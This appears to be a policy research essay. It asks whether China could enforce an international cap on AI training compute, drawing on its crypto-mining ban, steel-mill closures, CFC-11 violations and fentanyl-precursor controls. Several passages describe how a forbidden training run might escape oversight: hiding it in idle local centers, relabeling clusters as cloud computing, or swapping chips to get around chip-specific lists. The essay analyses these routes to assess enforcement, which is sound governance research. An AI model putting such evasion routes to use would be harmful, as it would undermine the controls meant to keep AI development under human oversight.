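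Punishing officials could change local behavior quickly. On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a well-known supporter of technology companies, for suspected violations of discipline and law. The next day, shares in the AI chipmaker Biren fell 24.7% in Hong Kong and *Study Times* published its attack on wasteful computing centers. The notice named no companies and nothing public connects the case to computing, so the timing may be a coincidence. Officials elsewhere may still become more careful about backing chip projects.

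Local debt gives Beijing another reason to press harder. According to official figures, local governments' hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025, because Beijing has been swapping it for official bonds. *Study Times* warned that computing centers without customers could drain local state capital and create financial risks. Beijing would have to deal with those losses itself, which makes its objection to waste more credible than if it rested only on a general preference for orderly planning.

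### Idle centers and frontier clusters

A city can have thousands of unused AI chips while DeepSeek cannot find enough suitable ones to train its next model. *Study Times* explains that local state-backed companies bought low- and mid-range chips that cannot keep up with the growth of large models. Guo reports that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are fully booked, while most centers with lesser brands are idle, partly because customers would have to rewrite their software to use those chips. Some high-end cards still sell for 70% of their original price after five years.

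The research firm SemiAnalysis found that older data centers often cannot house AI servers, which need far more power and cooling per rack, and that converting them is expensive. Guancha points out that a thousand chips with slow links between them may do less useful work on a large model than two hundred well-tuned ones.

The shortage is harder to measure than these examples suggest. Guo calculates a 17% gap by comparing June's 2,185 EFLOPS with 2,576.5 EFLOPS of demand, but the demand figure is actually the capacity IDC and Inspur projected for 2026, and official capacity passed it by September. Leading platforms reportedly run at 90% to 95% utilization, while Guo finds that servers at clusters of 10,000 chips or more are only 25% to 40% used. Some of those clusters probably belong to state operators still looking for customers, and some of the difference between the two rates must come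 from different definitions of use.

Overseeing large clusters is a different problem, however. China had 42 at the end of 2025 and 52 by the middle of 2026. Their owners are mostly prominent companies that already deal with central ministries, and a campus like Envision's at Ulanqab is a national showpiece. Beijing's failure to stop a county from buying a few hundred mediocre chips is therefore weak evidence that it could not stop Alibaba from starting a training run.

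How much these local centers weaken enforcement depends on how many operations the limit allows. A center with 1,000 H100-class chips, running at a third of their rated speed, would need about 95 years to reach 10^27 operations. Under that limit, enforcers could ignore nearly all of the neglected local centers. The same center would reach 10^24 operations, the strictest proposed ceiling, in about five weeks, or in most of a year with chips a tenth as fast. Someone could break a limit that strict at hundreds of underused local centers, which belong to the officials who have been slowest to respond to Beijing.

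Idle centers would also be tempting places to hide a training run. The half-empty western center in the press reports costs more than 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million) a year to operate. A run of 10^24 operations would bring in roughly $1.7 million at ordinary rental prices, more than a third of that, and a manager losing money every month might not ask what the customer was training. But that manager would also have less reason than a city like Ulanqab to resist a limit that came with compensation. Beijing could probably buy out or merge many of these centers for much less than they cost to build.

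## Past campaigns to shut down mining, factories and steel mills

Beijing has only asked local governments to build AI centers more carefully, but in other industries it has made them shut down operations. In 2016 and 2017, officials closed hundreds of illegal steel mills. In 2021 they banned cryptocurrency mining, and later that year provinces cut power to factories, partly to meet Beijing's energy targets. These well-known campaigns probably show Beijing at its most effective, since failed ones would have attracted less attention.

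Scholars call this way of governing campaign-style enforcement. Central leaders pick one problem, set a deadline, send inspectors and punish local officials who lag behind. Beijing still runs such campaigns. In July 2026 several central bodies, including the Supreme People's Court, launched a drive against illegal ore mining and falsified safety records, according to Global Times' *China launches multi-agency campaign to crack down on illegal mining* (2026). Leaders can focus fully on only a few campaigns at a time. An AI limit would have to keep working for years, including after the inspectors left.

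### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves it earns new coins. The combined speed of all the machines is called the hashrate, usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), or 10^18 guesses a second. Mining machines cannot train AI models, but a large mining farm, like an AI center, is a warehouse full of chips that uses a great deal of electricity. This makes the mining ban the closest precedent for an AI limit.

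In May 2021 the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Inner Mongolia had already begun closing mines that spring after missing its energy target. Other provinces acted within weeks of the call, and in June officials in Sichuan gave 26 sites two days to close. An industry executive told The Information that miners were selling their machines or moving them to countries such as Kazakhstan.

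Detailed national rules came only in September, when the NDRC, the central bank and nine other authorities issued a joint notice, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). The notice barred power companies from supplying miners and prohibited public funding for new projects, according to a summary on gov.cn, the government's website. Most large mines had closed by then, more in response to a political signal and local orders than to detailed national rules.

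The best-known estimates of where Bitcoin miners operate come from a research group at the University of Cambridge. Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining had fallen substantially before the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published later figures in *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The most recent estimates are from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, in two reports titled *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025; Philpot, 2026).

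| Date | China's estimated share | Estimated hashrate in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | | Rauchs |
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | Roughly 70 EH/s | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
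| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Philpot |

The figure of 70 EH/s assumes that the whole network was about as large in April 2021 as in January. If so, miners in China now have more computing power than before the ban, although their share of the world total is much smaller. They probably use less electricity, because newer machines need far less per guess.

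### Whether the fall and the recovery were real

Miners usually join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards. A pool's server can see the internet address each miner connects from. A few pools sent the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance a breakdown by country, which its researchers scaled up to the whole network. These pools handled only 32% to 38% of the total hashrate, according to the centre's *Methodology*.

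A miner who connects through a virtual private network or another proxy appears to be wherever the proxy is. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany appeared to have 4.68% and 4.48% of the world's mining. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, attributed these shares to rerouted connections because he knew of little or no growth in mining in either country. Proxies had also distorted the figures for Chinese provinces. One pool's data showed so much mining in Zhejiang that the researchers spread Zhejiang's total among other provinces.

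The reported fall to zero therefore overstated the real decline. The reported recovery to 30 EH/s within a month was also too abrupt, since miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites so quickly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners never stopped, but used foreign proxies while the risk seemed greatest and later switched to Chinese ones, so they showed up as Chinese again. A nearby proxy is more profitable because a slow connection can cost a miner some rewards.

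The total hashrate provides a check that proxies cannot distort, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly the network solves its puzzles. Rauchs notes that it fell by 38% in June 2021. If China had 46% of the network before the fall and miners elsewhere kept running, the Chinese machines still working would have made up at most 8% of the original total. That is about a sixth of China's earlier capacity, or some 12 EH/s, so the rest had actually shut down.

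These figures suggest that much of September's 30 EH/s had restarted over the summer, although some foreign miners may also have switched off in June, when the price of bitcoin was low. By early September the total hashrate had risen as much as 55% from its July low. An executive at BIT Mining told Fortune (2021) that Chinese miners might already be restarting their machines overseas. Some were probably restarting them in China. Miners complied within about six weeks, but a little under half of the original capacity was running again, or visible again, within another three months.

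The evidence since then is thinner. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists pool data only up to January 2022. Its later *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* surveyed 49 mining firms covering 48% of the network but, as CoinGeek points out, had no data on China's share. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) combines pool data with machine sales and use of the company's own firmware. Sales records are harder to disguise than internet addresses, but the result is still one company's estimate.

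### How officials found miners and how miners hid

Officials looked for miners in electricity records and internet traffic, and Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for tips. In November 2021, Jiangsu's telecom regulator reported 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, with a total electricity use of about 260,000 kWh a day. That averages 2.4 kW per address, less than a typical Bitcoin machine draws. The regulator could find operations this small because mining traffic goes to mining pools and is easy to recognize unless disguised.

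The same month, an NDRC spokeswoman said the next targets were large clusters and state-owned organizations, and that anyone caught could face punitive electricity prices, Forkast reported. Officials had good reason to look at state bodies. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, had supported a company with more than 160,000 mining machines, which at one point used about a tenth of the city's electricity. He had officials falsify statistics to conceal the mining. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

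Mining on that scale was widely known in Fuzhou, but the people who should have reported it to Beijing were protecting it. The September 2021 notice required officials to distinguish mining from legitimate industries such as big data and cloud computing, and banned promoting mining in the name of the digital economy. A mayor who wanted to keep a forbidden AI cluster could also call it big data or cloud computing, with more justification than for a mining operation.

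Private miners who stayed in China mostly spread their machines over small sites and used power from outside the public grid. Many are thought to be in Xinjiang, a region three times the size of France with plenty of cheap energy. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that people in the supply chain described brokers shipping sizeable batches of machines there in 2025, though nobody could confirm how many.

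Inspections in Xinjiang in December 2025 show how hard it is to measure enforcement from outside. Jack Jianping Kong, a mining-chip executive, claimed that at least 400,000 bitcoin-mining machines had gone offline, removing 100 EH/s of computing power. Industry sources gave a similar account in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang amid* (Harper, 2025), and one said that the central government had ordered the inspections. But a cold snap had forced American miners to cut their power use the same weekend. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) compared the mining pools one by one and put the lasting loss at about 20 EH/s.

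Later estimates fit the smaller figure. China's hashrate fell from 145 to 115 EH/s between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while low bitcoin prices shrank the whole network by about 9%. At that rate, China would still have had about 132 EH/s, so enforcement could account for roughly 17 EH/s of the drop.

TheEnergyMag also suggests that some miners may have switched off during inspections and then restarted. It says officials had tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang until operators began boasting about it on social media. If so, the surviving mines are as much a sign that enforcement was a low priority as that the state's capacity to enforce was weak.

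Beijing has kept repeating its order to stop cryptocurrency mining. In February 2026 eight authorities replaced the 2021 notice on virtual currencies with a stricter one, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* (2026). U.Today's *China Enacts Fresh Crypto Crackdown* (2026) reports that the NDRC is to lead the control of mining. Regional authorities must close the remaining farms, according to Fakti.bg's *China confirms ban on cryptocurrency transactions and mining*. That November the State Council was still reporting to lawmakers on its efforts to curb mining, according to EconoTimes' *China’s State Council Details Oversight of Tokenization, Virtual Currencies* (2026).

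If the Bitcoin mining machines in China use about 20 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible average for a fairly modern fleet, 115 EH/s takes 2.3 GW, enough to power about 2.3 million H100s at one kilowatt each. Even if Hashrate Index has overestimated China's share by a factor of two, more than a gigawatt of banned computing has survived for five years. A determined campaign could probably remove more of it, but enforcing a limit that allowed only small clusters would require the same determination all the time.

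### The power cuts of 2021

The mining ban was a central order to close one industry, whereas the power cuts in autumn 2021 began with a target that provinces chose how to meet. In August 2021 the NDRC published a scorecard of provinces' progress on their dual-control targets in the first half of the year. Nine provinces and regions, including the major industrial provinces Guangdong and Jiangsu, received a red mark because their energy use per unit of output had risen. The NDRC also froze energy reviews for new energy-intensive projects in cities where energy use per unit of output had risen.

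With four months left in the year, officials chose measures that would change the figures quickly. Yunnan told makers of industrial silicon and yellow phosphorus to limit monthly output to a tenth of August's level for the rest of the year. A textile district in Zhejiang closed about 160 plants until the end of September. Parts of Guangdong let factories use grid power only a few days a week.

Coal shortages made the cuts much worse. Coal prices had soared while the state kept electricity prices nearly fixed, so power stations lost money on each kilowatt-hour and had little reason to buy more fuel. In the northeast, homes lost power without warning in late September, and 23 workers at a metal-casting factory suffered carbon monoxide poisoning after the ventilation failed. Grid operators made those cuts mainly to keep the system from collapsing, rather than to meet energy targets.

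This makes it hard to say how far provinces were obeying Beijing. The orders in Yunnan and Zhejiang are better evidence than the blackouts in the northeast, because local officials chose particular energy-hungry industries and set dates or quotas for them. National figures mix the two causes. Steel output in September was 21% lower than a year earlier, but steelmakers had separate instructions not to exceed their 2020 output.

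Goldman Sachs estimated that the cuts affected as much as 44% of China's industrial activity, and lowered its forecast for the year's economic growth from 8.2% to 7.8%, a difference of about 450 billion yuan ($70 billion). The government later reported growth of 8.1%, so the damage over the whole year may have been smaller. Provinces had accepted a visible loss of output to meet a target, which counts against the theory that they bargain over every costly order.

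Beijing soon changed the rules. The Politburo had already criticized "campaign-style" carbon cutting in July 2021. In October the NDRC allowed coal-fired electricity prices to rise by up to 20%, with no cap for energy-intensive users, and pressed mines to produce more coal. In December the leadership decided to stop counting new renewable energy and fuels used as raw materials toward total energy consumption. In March 2022 the government replaced the annual target for energy use per unit of output with a five-year assessment. The strictest rationing lasted weeks and ended because coal supplies recovered and the central government loosened its targets.

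Something similar had happened in 2010, when local governments cut power to meet a five-year energy target and one county in Hebei cut off homes and a hospital. Beijing had apparently still not found a way to prevent the last-minute rush. An annual cap on AI compute might produce the same pattern, with cities building freely until autumn and switching servers off in December. Breaches of a ceiling on training runs would be harder to correct, because a province can make up for excess energy use by closing factories later, but nobody can undo a forbidden training run after the developer has saved the model.

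Some factories kept running on diesel generators, and by October some filling stations were rationing diesel. The generators were not secret, but an official who looked only at grid meters would have missed their output.

### The illegal steel mills

The steel campaign of 2016–17 is the best evidence about hidden capacity. Small mills melted scrap metal in induction furnaces, which give the operator little control over impurities. The steel bars they made were cheap but often too weak for the buildings that used them. The government had classed this kind of production as obsolete for more than a decade, but local officials tolerated the mills for their jobs and taxes. Because the mills were illegal, official steel statistics largely left them out.

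In late 2016 the State Council sent investigators to the Huada mill in Jiangsu. The authorities punished more than 100 people over the case and disciplined a provincial vice-governor. They then set 30 June 2017 as the deadline for closing every such mill in China. Inspectors required owners to dismantle the furnaces and remove the transformers that powered them, since a furnace that was only switched off could be restarted the following week.

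By the deadline, officials said they had closed more than 600 producers with a combined capacity of about 140 million tonnes a year, nearly twice the annual output of American steelmakers. They had reason to exaggerate, but scrap exports show that much of this capacity did shut down. China's scrap exports rose from about a thousand tonnes in 2016 to more than two million in 2017 because the mills that used to buy the scrap had closed.

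The World Steel Association, an industry body, provided an estimate of the hidden output. In October 2017 it expected recorded steel use in China to rise by 12.4% that year, but put the real growth at only 3%. It attributed the rest to customers who had switched from illegal mills to legal ones, whose output the statistics did include. Chinese steel use in 2016 was officially about 681 million tonnes, so the missing steel came to roughly

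681 × (0.124 − 0.03) ≈ 64 million tonnes.

An industry with furnaces, chimneys and fleets of trucks had thus been producing steel equal to about 9% of the official total without being counted in it. Dividing 64 million tonnes by the claimed capacity gives a utilization rate of 46%, which is plausible for small mills, though officials may also have overcounted the capacity. Local governments, power suppliers and buyers must have known about many of these mills but had no reason to report them to Beijing. China's official count of AI compute may also miss small clusters, which are harder to detect by satellite than furnaces.

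The closure lasted better than the mining ban. Inspectors found scattered revivals in later years, some of them disguised as foundries, which can legally use induction furnaces. I know of no evidence of a return on the original scale.

The closures probably lasted partly because owners had lost their equipment and partly because the large legal mills, many of them state-owned, had gained customers and higher prices, which gave them good reason to report any rival that reopened. Total steel output still grew, from 832 million tonnes in 2017 to 1,065 million in 2020, because the legal mills expanded.

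Alibaba or DeepSeek might likewise welcome a campaign against unregistered clusters that compete with them for chips, but they would have no such reason to support a limit on the largest training runs, which would restrict them.

### How AI clusters differ from miners

Of the three campaigns, the mining ban most closely resembles an AI limit, but some differences between the two would make an AI limit easier to enforce and others harder.

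| Feature | Bitcoin miners | AI clusters | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A shed with a few machines can make money | A run of 10^27 operations in 90 days needs at least 129 MW | Easier under a high ceiling, little help under a low one |
| Number | Very many small sites | 52 sites with more than 10,000 chips, and an unknown number of smaller ones | Easier for the largest sites |
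| Network | A slow connection to a pool | Very fast links between chips | Easier, because owners cannot scatter the chips freely |
| Forbidden use | The machine itself is proof | The same chips do permitted work | Harder |
| Value | About $0.07 of income per kWh | About $2 of income per kWh | Harder |
| Political backing | Official label "to be eliminated" | National priority | Much harder |

Officials already have better information about large AI centers than they had about miners. In January 2026 the industry ministry began broad automated monitoring of computing capacity, according to *FinancialPolicyInformationWeekly* (2026). A miner in Xinjiang could leave the grid and split up his machines, but a company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together. Linking distant sites would weaken the officials' advantage, though each site would still need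 many chips and fast connections.

Network traffic may be less useful for finding AI clusters than for finding Bitcoin mines. Miners in Jiangsu revealed themselves by contacting mining pools, but a cluster that trains a model in one building exchanges nearly all its data inside that building and need not contact anyone outside. Inspectors who found a mine in 2021 needed no further evidence, because Bitcoin machines can only mine. If they found a hall full of AI chips, they would have to determine what the chips had been computing.

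Raising electricity prices is a poor way to shut down AI data centers because AI chips earn far more per kWh than cryptocurrency mining does. Philpot puts miners' income in mid-2026 at a little over $30 a day for each quadrillion guesses per second. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, this uses 480 kWh a day, so a miner earns about $0.07 per kWh. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and draws one kilowatt earns nearly thirty times as much per kWh. A price of just under $0.50 per kWh, ten times what data centers in Inner Mongolia pay, would bankrupt any miner but take less than a quarter of the H100's income.

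Electricity from diesel generators costs roughly $0.25 per kWh, which an AI company can easily afford but a cryptocurrency miner cannot. An owner of AI chips could therefore keep operating for longer after a power cut, and would have more money to spend on hiding or on bribing a local official. However, AI chips are worth more to confiscate, and a large company has far more to lose than an anonymous miner.

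China's ban on cryptocurrency mining mostly moved the activity abroad. By December 2021 the world's hashrate had almost fully recovered, partly because Chinese machines had restarted in Kazakhstan and elsewhere. An international AI limit, by contrast, would also bind the countries where Chinese developers might rent chips, if it worked.

The most important difference between cryptocurrency mining and AI computing is political support. In 2021 Beijing saw mining as a waste of power that contributed little to the economy, so the leadership lost almost nothing it valued by closing it. The same leadership wants much more AI compute. Miners obeyed quickly when Beijing opposed them, but the power cuts to factories are a better guide to what Beijing does when enforcement hurts something it wants. In that case, it loosened the rules within months.

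## China's record under earlier international commitments

Beijing shut down miners and steel mills for its own reasons. Under an AI limit, foreign governments would also expect results, so Beijing's promises to other governments are a closer precedent. Some of those promises required Chinese firms or agencies to stop making an ozone-destroying gas, control fentanyl and its ingredients, open chemical and nuclear sites to inspectors, or stop stealing foreign companies' secrets online.

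### A banned gas returns

CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required developing countries to stop making it by 2010. According to Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, China joined the treaty in 1991, reported that it had met the deadline, and has received more money than any other country from the fund that helps poorer members switch to other chemicals.

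In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes, although governments were reporting almost no production.

Scientists can calculate world emissions without asking any government. They measure the gas at 13 remote sites, and they know roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys it:

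emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + yearly amount destroyed.

In 2019 the atmosphere held about 5,300 thousand tonnes of CFC-11. About 1/52 of it, or 102 thousand tonnes, broke down each year, but the total was falling by only 1% a year, or 53 thousand tonnes, so factories and old foam must have emitted about 49 thousand tonnes. The full calculation gives 52 ± 10 thousand tonnes.

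To find the source, other researchers used stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When a plume of the gas arrived, they used wind records to work out where the air had been. Much of the gas had come from Shandong and Hebei provinces. The table gives estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year, from *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) by NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency.

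| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

NOAA puts the rise in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China at 7 ± 4. That margin is wide, so the estimate alone would be suggestive but not conclusive. But emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, also rose and fell in the same region. Old foam leaking faster would not explain the extra carbon tetrachloride, so somebody was almost certainly making new CFC-11.

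Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the later fall in world emissions. Nobody has identified where the rest of the fall occurred, because few stations cover the rest of Asia, Africa and South America. The evidence against factories in Shandong and Hebei is therefore much stronger than the evidence of violations elsewhere. A treaty that relied on such measurements would weigh most heavily on countries upwind of a good station.

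### From denial to a crackdown

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, accused 18 Chinese companies of selling or using CFC-11. Its investigators had bought chemicals online and tested them. China's representative at a treaty meeting that month called the accusations baseless. Officials had followed up on 19 firms named by the group. They had found nothing at nine, were still investigating another nine, and were awaiting test results for one.

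By November the Chinese delegation had changed its position. It acknowledged that China's system for monitoring such gases was "extremely weak" and reported a national inspection campaign. Officials had visited 1,172 companies between August and October, according to the Chinese government's own account, which the UN circulated as UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $33,000 each.

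Officials also destroyed three illegal plants in 2018 and 2019, one behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning and two in idle workshops in Henan. Together the sites held about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and enough carbon tetrachloride (248 tonnes) to make some 220 tonnes more. The combined total is about two weeks' worth of the extra emissions from eastern China. Nobody could tell from the seizures alone whether officials had caught the main producers, because stocks on the day of a raid do not show how much a plant had already made, and inspectors found no production records at the Liaoning site.

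The air measurements were more conclusive than the seizures. By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were no higher than before the violation, so most of the illegal production had evidently stopped. It is less clear that the 2018 campaign stopped it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 began falling one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017. Beijing's air-pollution inspectors were active in Hebei and Shandong at the time and may have closed some of the plants while looking for other pollutants.

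There is little sign that Beijing wanted the violation. Yang reports that, according to the EIA, foam makers went back to CFC-11 because the treaty's next phase-out had raised the price of the chemical that had replaced it. The savings went to small private firms, while the government risked its standing in a treaty that gave it funding. Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reports that factory managers told the EIA inspections were rare and evidence was easy to hide.

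Beijing had some warning, though. China Daily reported an official count of 73 cases involving illegal ozone-depleting substances between 2010 and mid-2018. Fourteen of them involved a total of 84 tonnes of CFC-11, equal to less than five days of the extra emissions. Yang argues that regulators did not expect the gas to return and lacked the equipment and procedures to look for it. They monitored about 50 large chemical producers closely but hardly checked thousands of small foam makers. An AI regulator that monitored only the 52 largest sites could make the same mistake under a strict ceiling.

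After the scandal, officials focused on the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. Only 16 Chinese plants generated it as a by-product, so the environment ministry ordered them to install meters and stationed supervisors on site in two-week shifts. Ten legal producers of a related gas set up a hotline and offered informants 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. A ministry that wanted to control AI chips could likewise station staff in a few factories instead of searching for chips across China.

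Some doubts about China's compliance remain. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates from about 12,000 air samples that the region still emitted 7.6 ± 1.7 thousand tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. Factories may legally use the chemical as a raw material, so these emissions do not prove that CFC-11 production has resumed. China has also been under suspicion since 2022 over another gas, HFC-23. It reported that it had eliminated 99.8% of its emissions from one main source, but *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* finds that world emissions do not match what governments have promised. This finding rests on a world total, which cannot show which government is at fault.

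The treaty parties never formally blamed or punished China over CFC-11, though Japan warned that it might struggle to keep paying into the fund if recipients were still producing the gas. China corrected the violation under little threat of punishment, probably because closing some small, illegal plants required almost no sacrifice.

For an AI limit, the delay in detection is more worrying than the denial. CFC-11 emissions started rising around 2013, but the world did not learn of it until 2018. A developer could finish a forbidden training run in three months, and computing releases no gas that could be detected in Japan. In both cases, some of the harm would be permanent. Foam made in eastern China now holds roughly 75 thousand extra tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out for decades.

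### Fentanyl and its ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a few milligrams can kill. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officers seized from shipments to the United States came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Governments banned each version by name, so sellers could avoid the bans by changing the molecule slightly, and laboratories could make thousands of versions.

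China closed that loophole at Washington's urging. In April 2019 three Chinese agencies put every fentanyl-type drug under control as a class, effective that May, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Illicit Fentanyl from China* (2021). In March 2025 the US State Department reported that officers had detected almost no fentanyl entering directly from China since the 2019 order. American agencies had no reason to overstate China's compliance, so this is good evidence that Chinese sellers obeyed or at least stopped using the direct route. However, Mexican production was already growing and would have replaced some of the direct trade anyway.

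American deaths from synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to a peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023. Mexican criminal groups were making the drugs from chemicals bought largely in China. Many of these chemicals are also used to make medicines, pesticides and plastics, so governments had not put them on control lists. Brookings' *China, Mexico, and America's fight against the fentanyl epidemic* reports that Chinese brokers knowingly sell them to Mexican criminal groups.

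Hubei Amarvel Biotech, a company in Wuhan, promised customers "100% safe" delivery to Mexico and suggested declaring the goods as motor oil or glue on import papers, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Embajadas de EE. UU. y China en México cruzan mensajes* (2026). American agents caught two of its employees in 2023 by luring them to Fiji. A New York court sentenced them to 15 and 25 years in prison.

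Liu (2026) told Congress in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* that the US State Department has no evidence that the Chinese government directs these shipments. But Beijing used its cooperation as a bargaining tool. In August 2022 it suspended drug talks with Washington because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. The talks resumed after Xi met President Biden in November 2023.

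China was also slow to meet a treaty duty to control fentanyl precursors. UN members voted in March 2022 to control three more of these chemicals, and China's controls on them took effect in September 2024, two and a half years later. China took about sixteen months to control two others that the UN added in 2024. AI rules would need updating more often than drug lists do, and a government could weaken a limit by making each update late.

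### What the 2025–26 promises have delivered

After Xi met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, the White House announced that China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control others. In November, Beijing began requiring export permits for 13 precursors bound for the United States, Mexico or Canada. It added three in May 2026 and two in September, bringing the total to 18, according to the Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Each addition came within weeks of a meeting between the two presidents.

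Washington imposed a fentanyl-related tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025, and the US Supreme Court struck it down a year later. Beijing added five more chemicals to its list after the ruling, which suggests that the tariff was not its only reason for acting. This is weak evidence of good faith, because Beijing still wanted successful summits and adding a chemical to a list is easy.

Liu points out that a country can list a chemical without enforcing the rule. To judge enforcement, she would look for refused export licenses, customs seizures, prosecutions, closed firms and blocked payments. The public record has examples of some of these but no totals.

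- In 2024 Chinese police told American prosecutors that they had made arrests over a chemical company, Hubei Aoks, and that the company had been dissolved.
- In May 2026 the FBI passed on information about two suspects, and by mid-August police in Hebei and elsewhere had arrested 21 people, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).
- In August 2026 a Chinese court convicted two men of trafficking precursors, three years after American agents supplied the information.

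The Hebei arrests are the most interesting of these because the chemicals were not on any control list. The State Department had complained in March 2025 that China often failed to act against sellers of unlisted precursors, and called enforcement "uneven and opaque". One case does not show that enforcement has changed.

American data on fentanyl are more encouraging but ambiguous. Deaths from synthetic opioids fell to about 37,400 in 2025, 52% below the peak. The US Drug Enforcement Administration found that fentanyl became less pure throughout 2024 and that some Chinese suppliers had grown wary of selling controlled precursors abroad, according to Dailyfly's *DEA Report Finds Fentanyl Purity Falling, But no Less Dangerous*. A 2026 study in *Science* argued that something had disrupted the supply.

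The timing makes it hard to credit China's formal controls. The *Science* study counted Reddit posts in which drug users complained of shortages. These rose in July 2023 and spiked later that year, according to the Inter-American Dialogue (2026). Xi and Biden did not meet until that November, and the next Chinese controls on precursors came in September 2024. Beijing may have quietly pressured sellers earlier, or Mexican groups may have had problems of their own. Liu thinks Chinese action may have contributed, along with wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone, better access to treatment and changes in how people use drugs.

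Shipping data suggest that much of the trade adapted. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), a University of Virginia study, examined shipments of suspect chemicals to Mexico between January 2020 and April 2026. The total volume stayed broadly stable, but the routes, companies, middlemen and types of chemical all changed. Some of those shipments were legitimate, so criminal shipments could have fallen even though the total stayed broadly stable.

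The two fentanyl promises differ mainly in how easily a seller can get around them. The 2019 order covered every variant of a drug with few lawful uses, but the precursor lists name particular chemicals, so a seller can switch to an unlisted one. Chinese developers could get around an AI limit that named particular chips in the same way, by buying a slightly different model or combining more of the weaker ones. A ceiling on total operations would prevent this.

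### Inspectors at chemical and nuclear sites

China has admitted foreign inspectors under arms treaties for decades. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Members must declare past weapons plants and any industrial plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from an international body in The Hague visit these plants. China declared former weapons plants, and the inspectors confirmed their destruction. Its chemical industry, among the largest in the world, has since received hundreds of routine inspections.

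Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. Inspectors can go elsewhere only if another member requests a "challenge inspection", and no member has ever requested one. In 2021 the US State Department reported that it could not certify China's compliance because of concerns about research on drugs and toxins that could serve as weapons. Routine inspections could not resolve these concerns, since the research was not at the sites they cover.

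The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state, which gives it fewer duties than countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries must accept inspections of all their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). China instead volunteers a list of civilian sites, from which the IAEA has chosen a few to inspect, including an enrichment plant. In 2002, China also agreed to report more about its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. These arrangements do not give inspectors access to China's military program.

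China voluntarily reported its stock of civilian plutonium to the IAEA every year, but it stopped after 2017 while building new plants that could separate more. This broke no binding rule, yet other governments lost the information just as it was becoming more useful. If an AI agreement relied on voluntary reports about large training runs, China could stop those reports too without breaking it.

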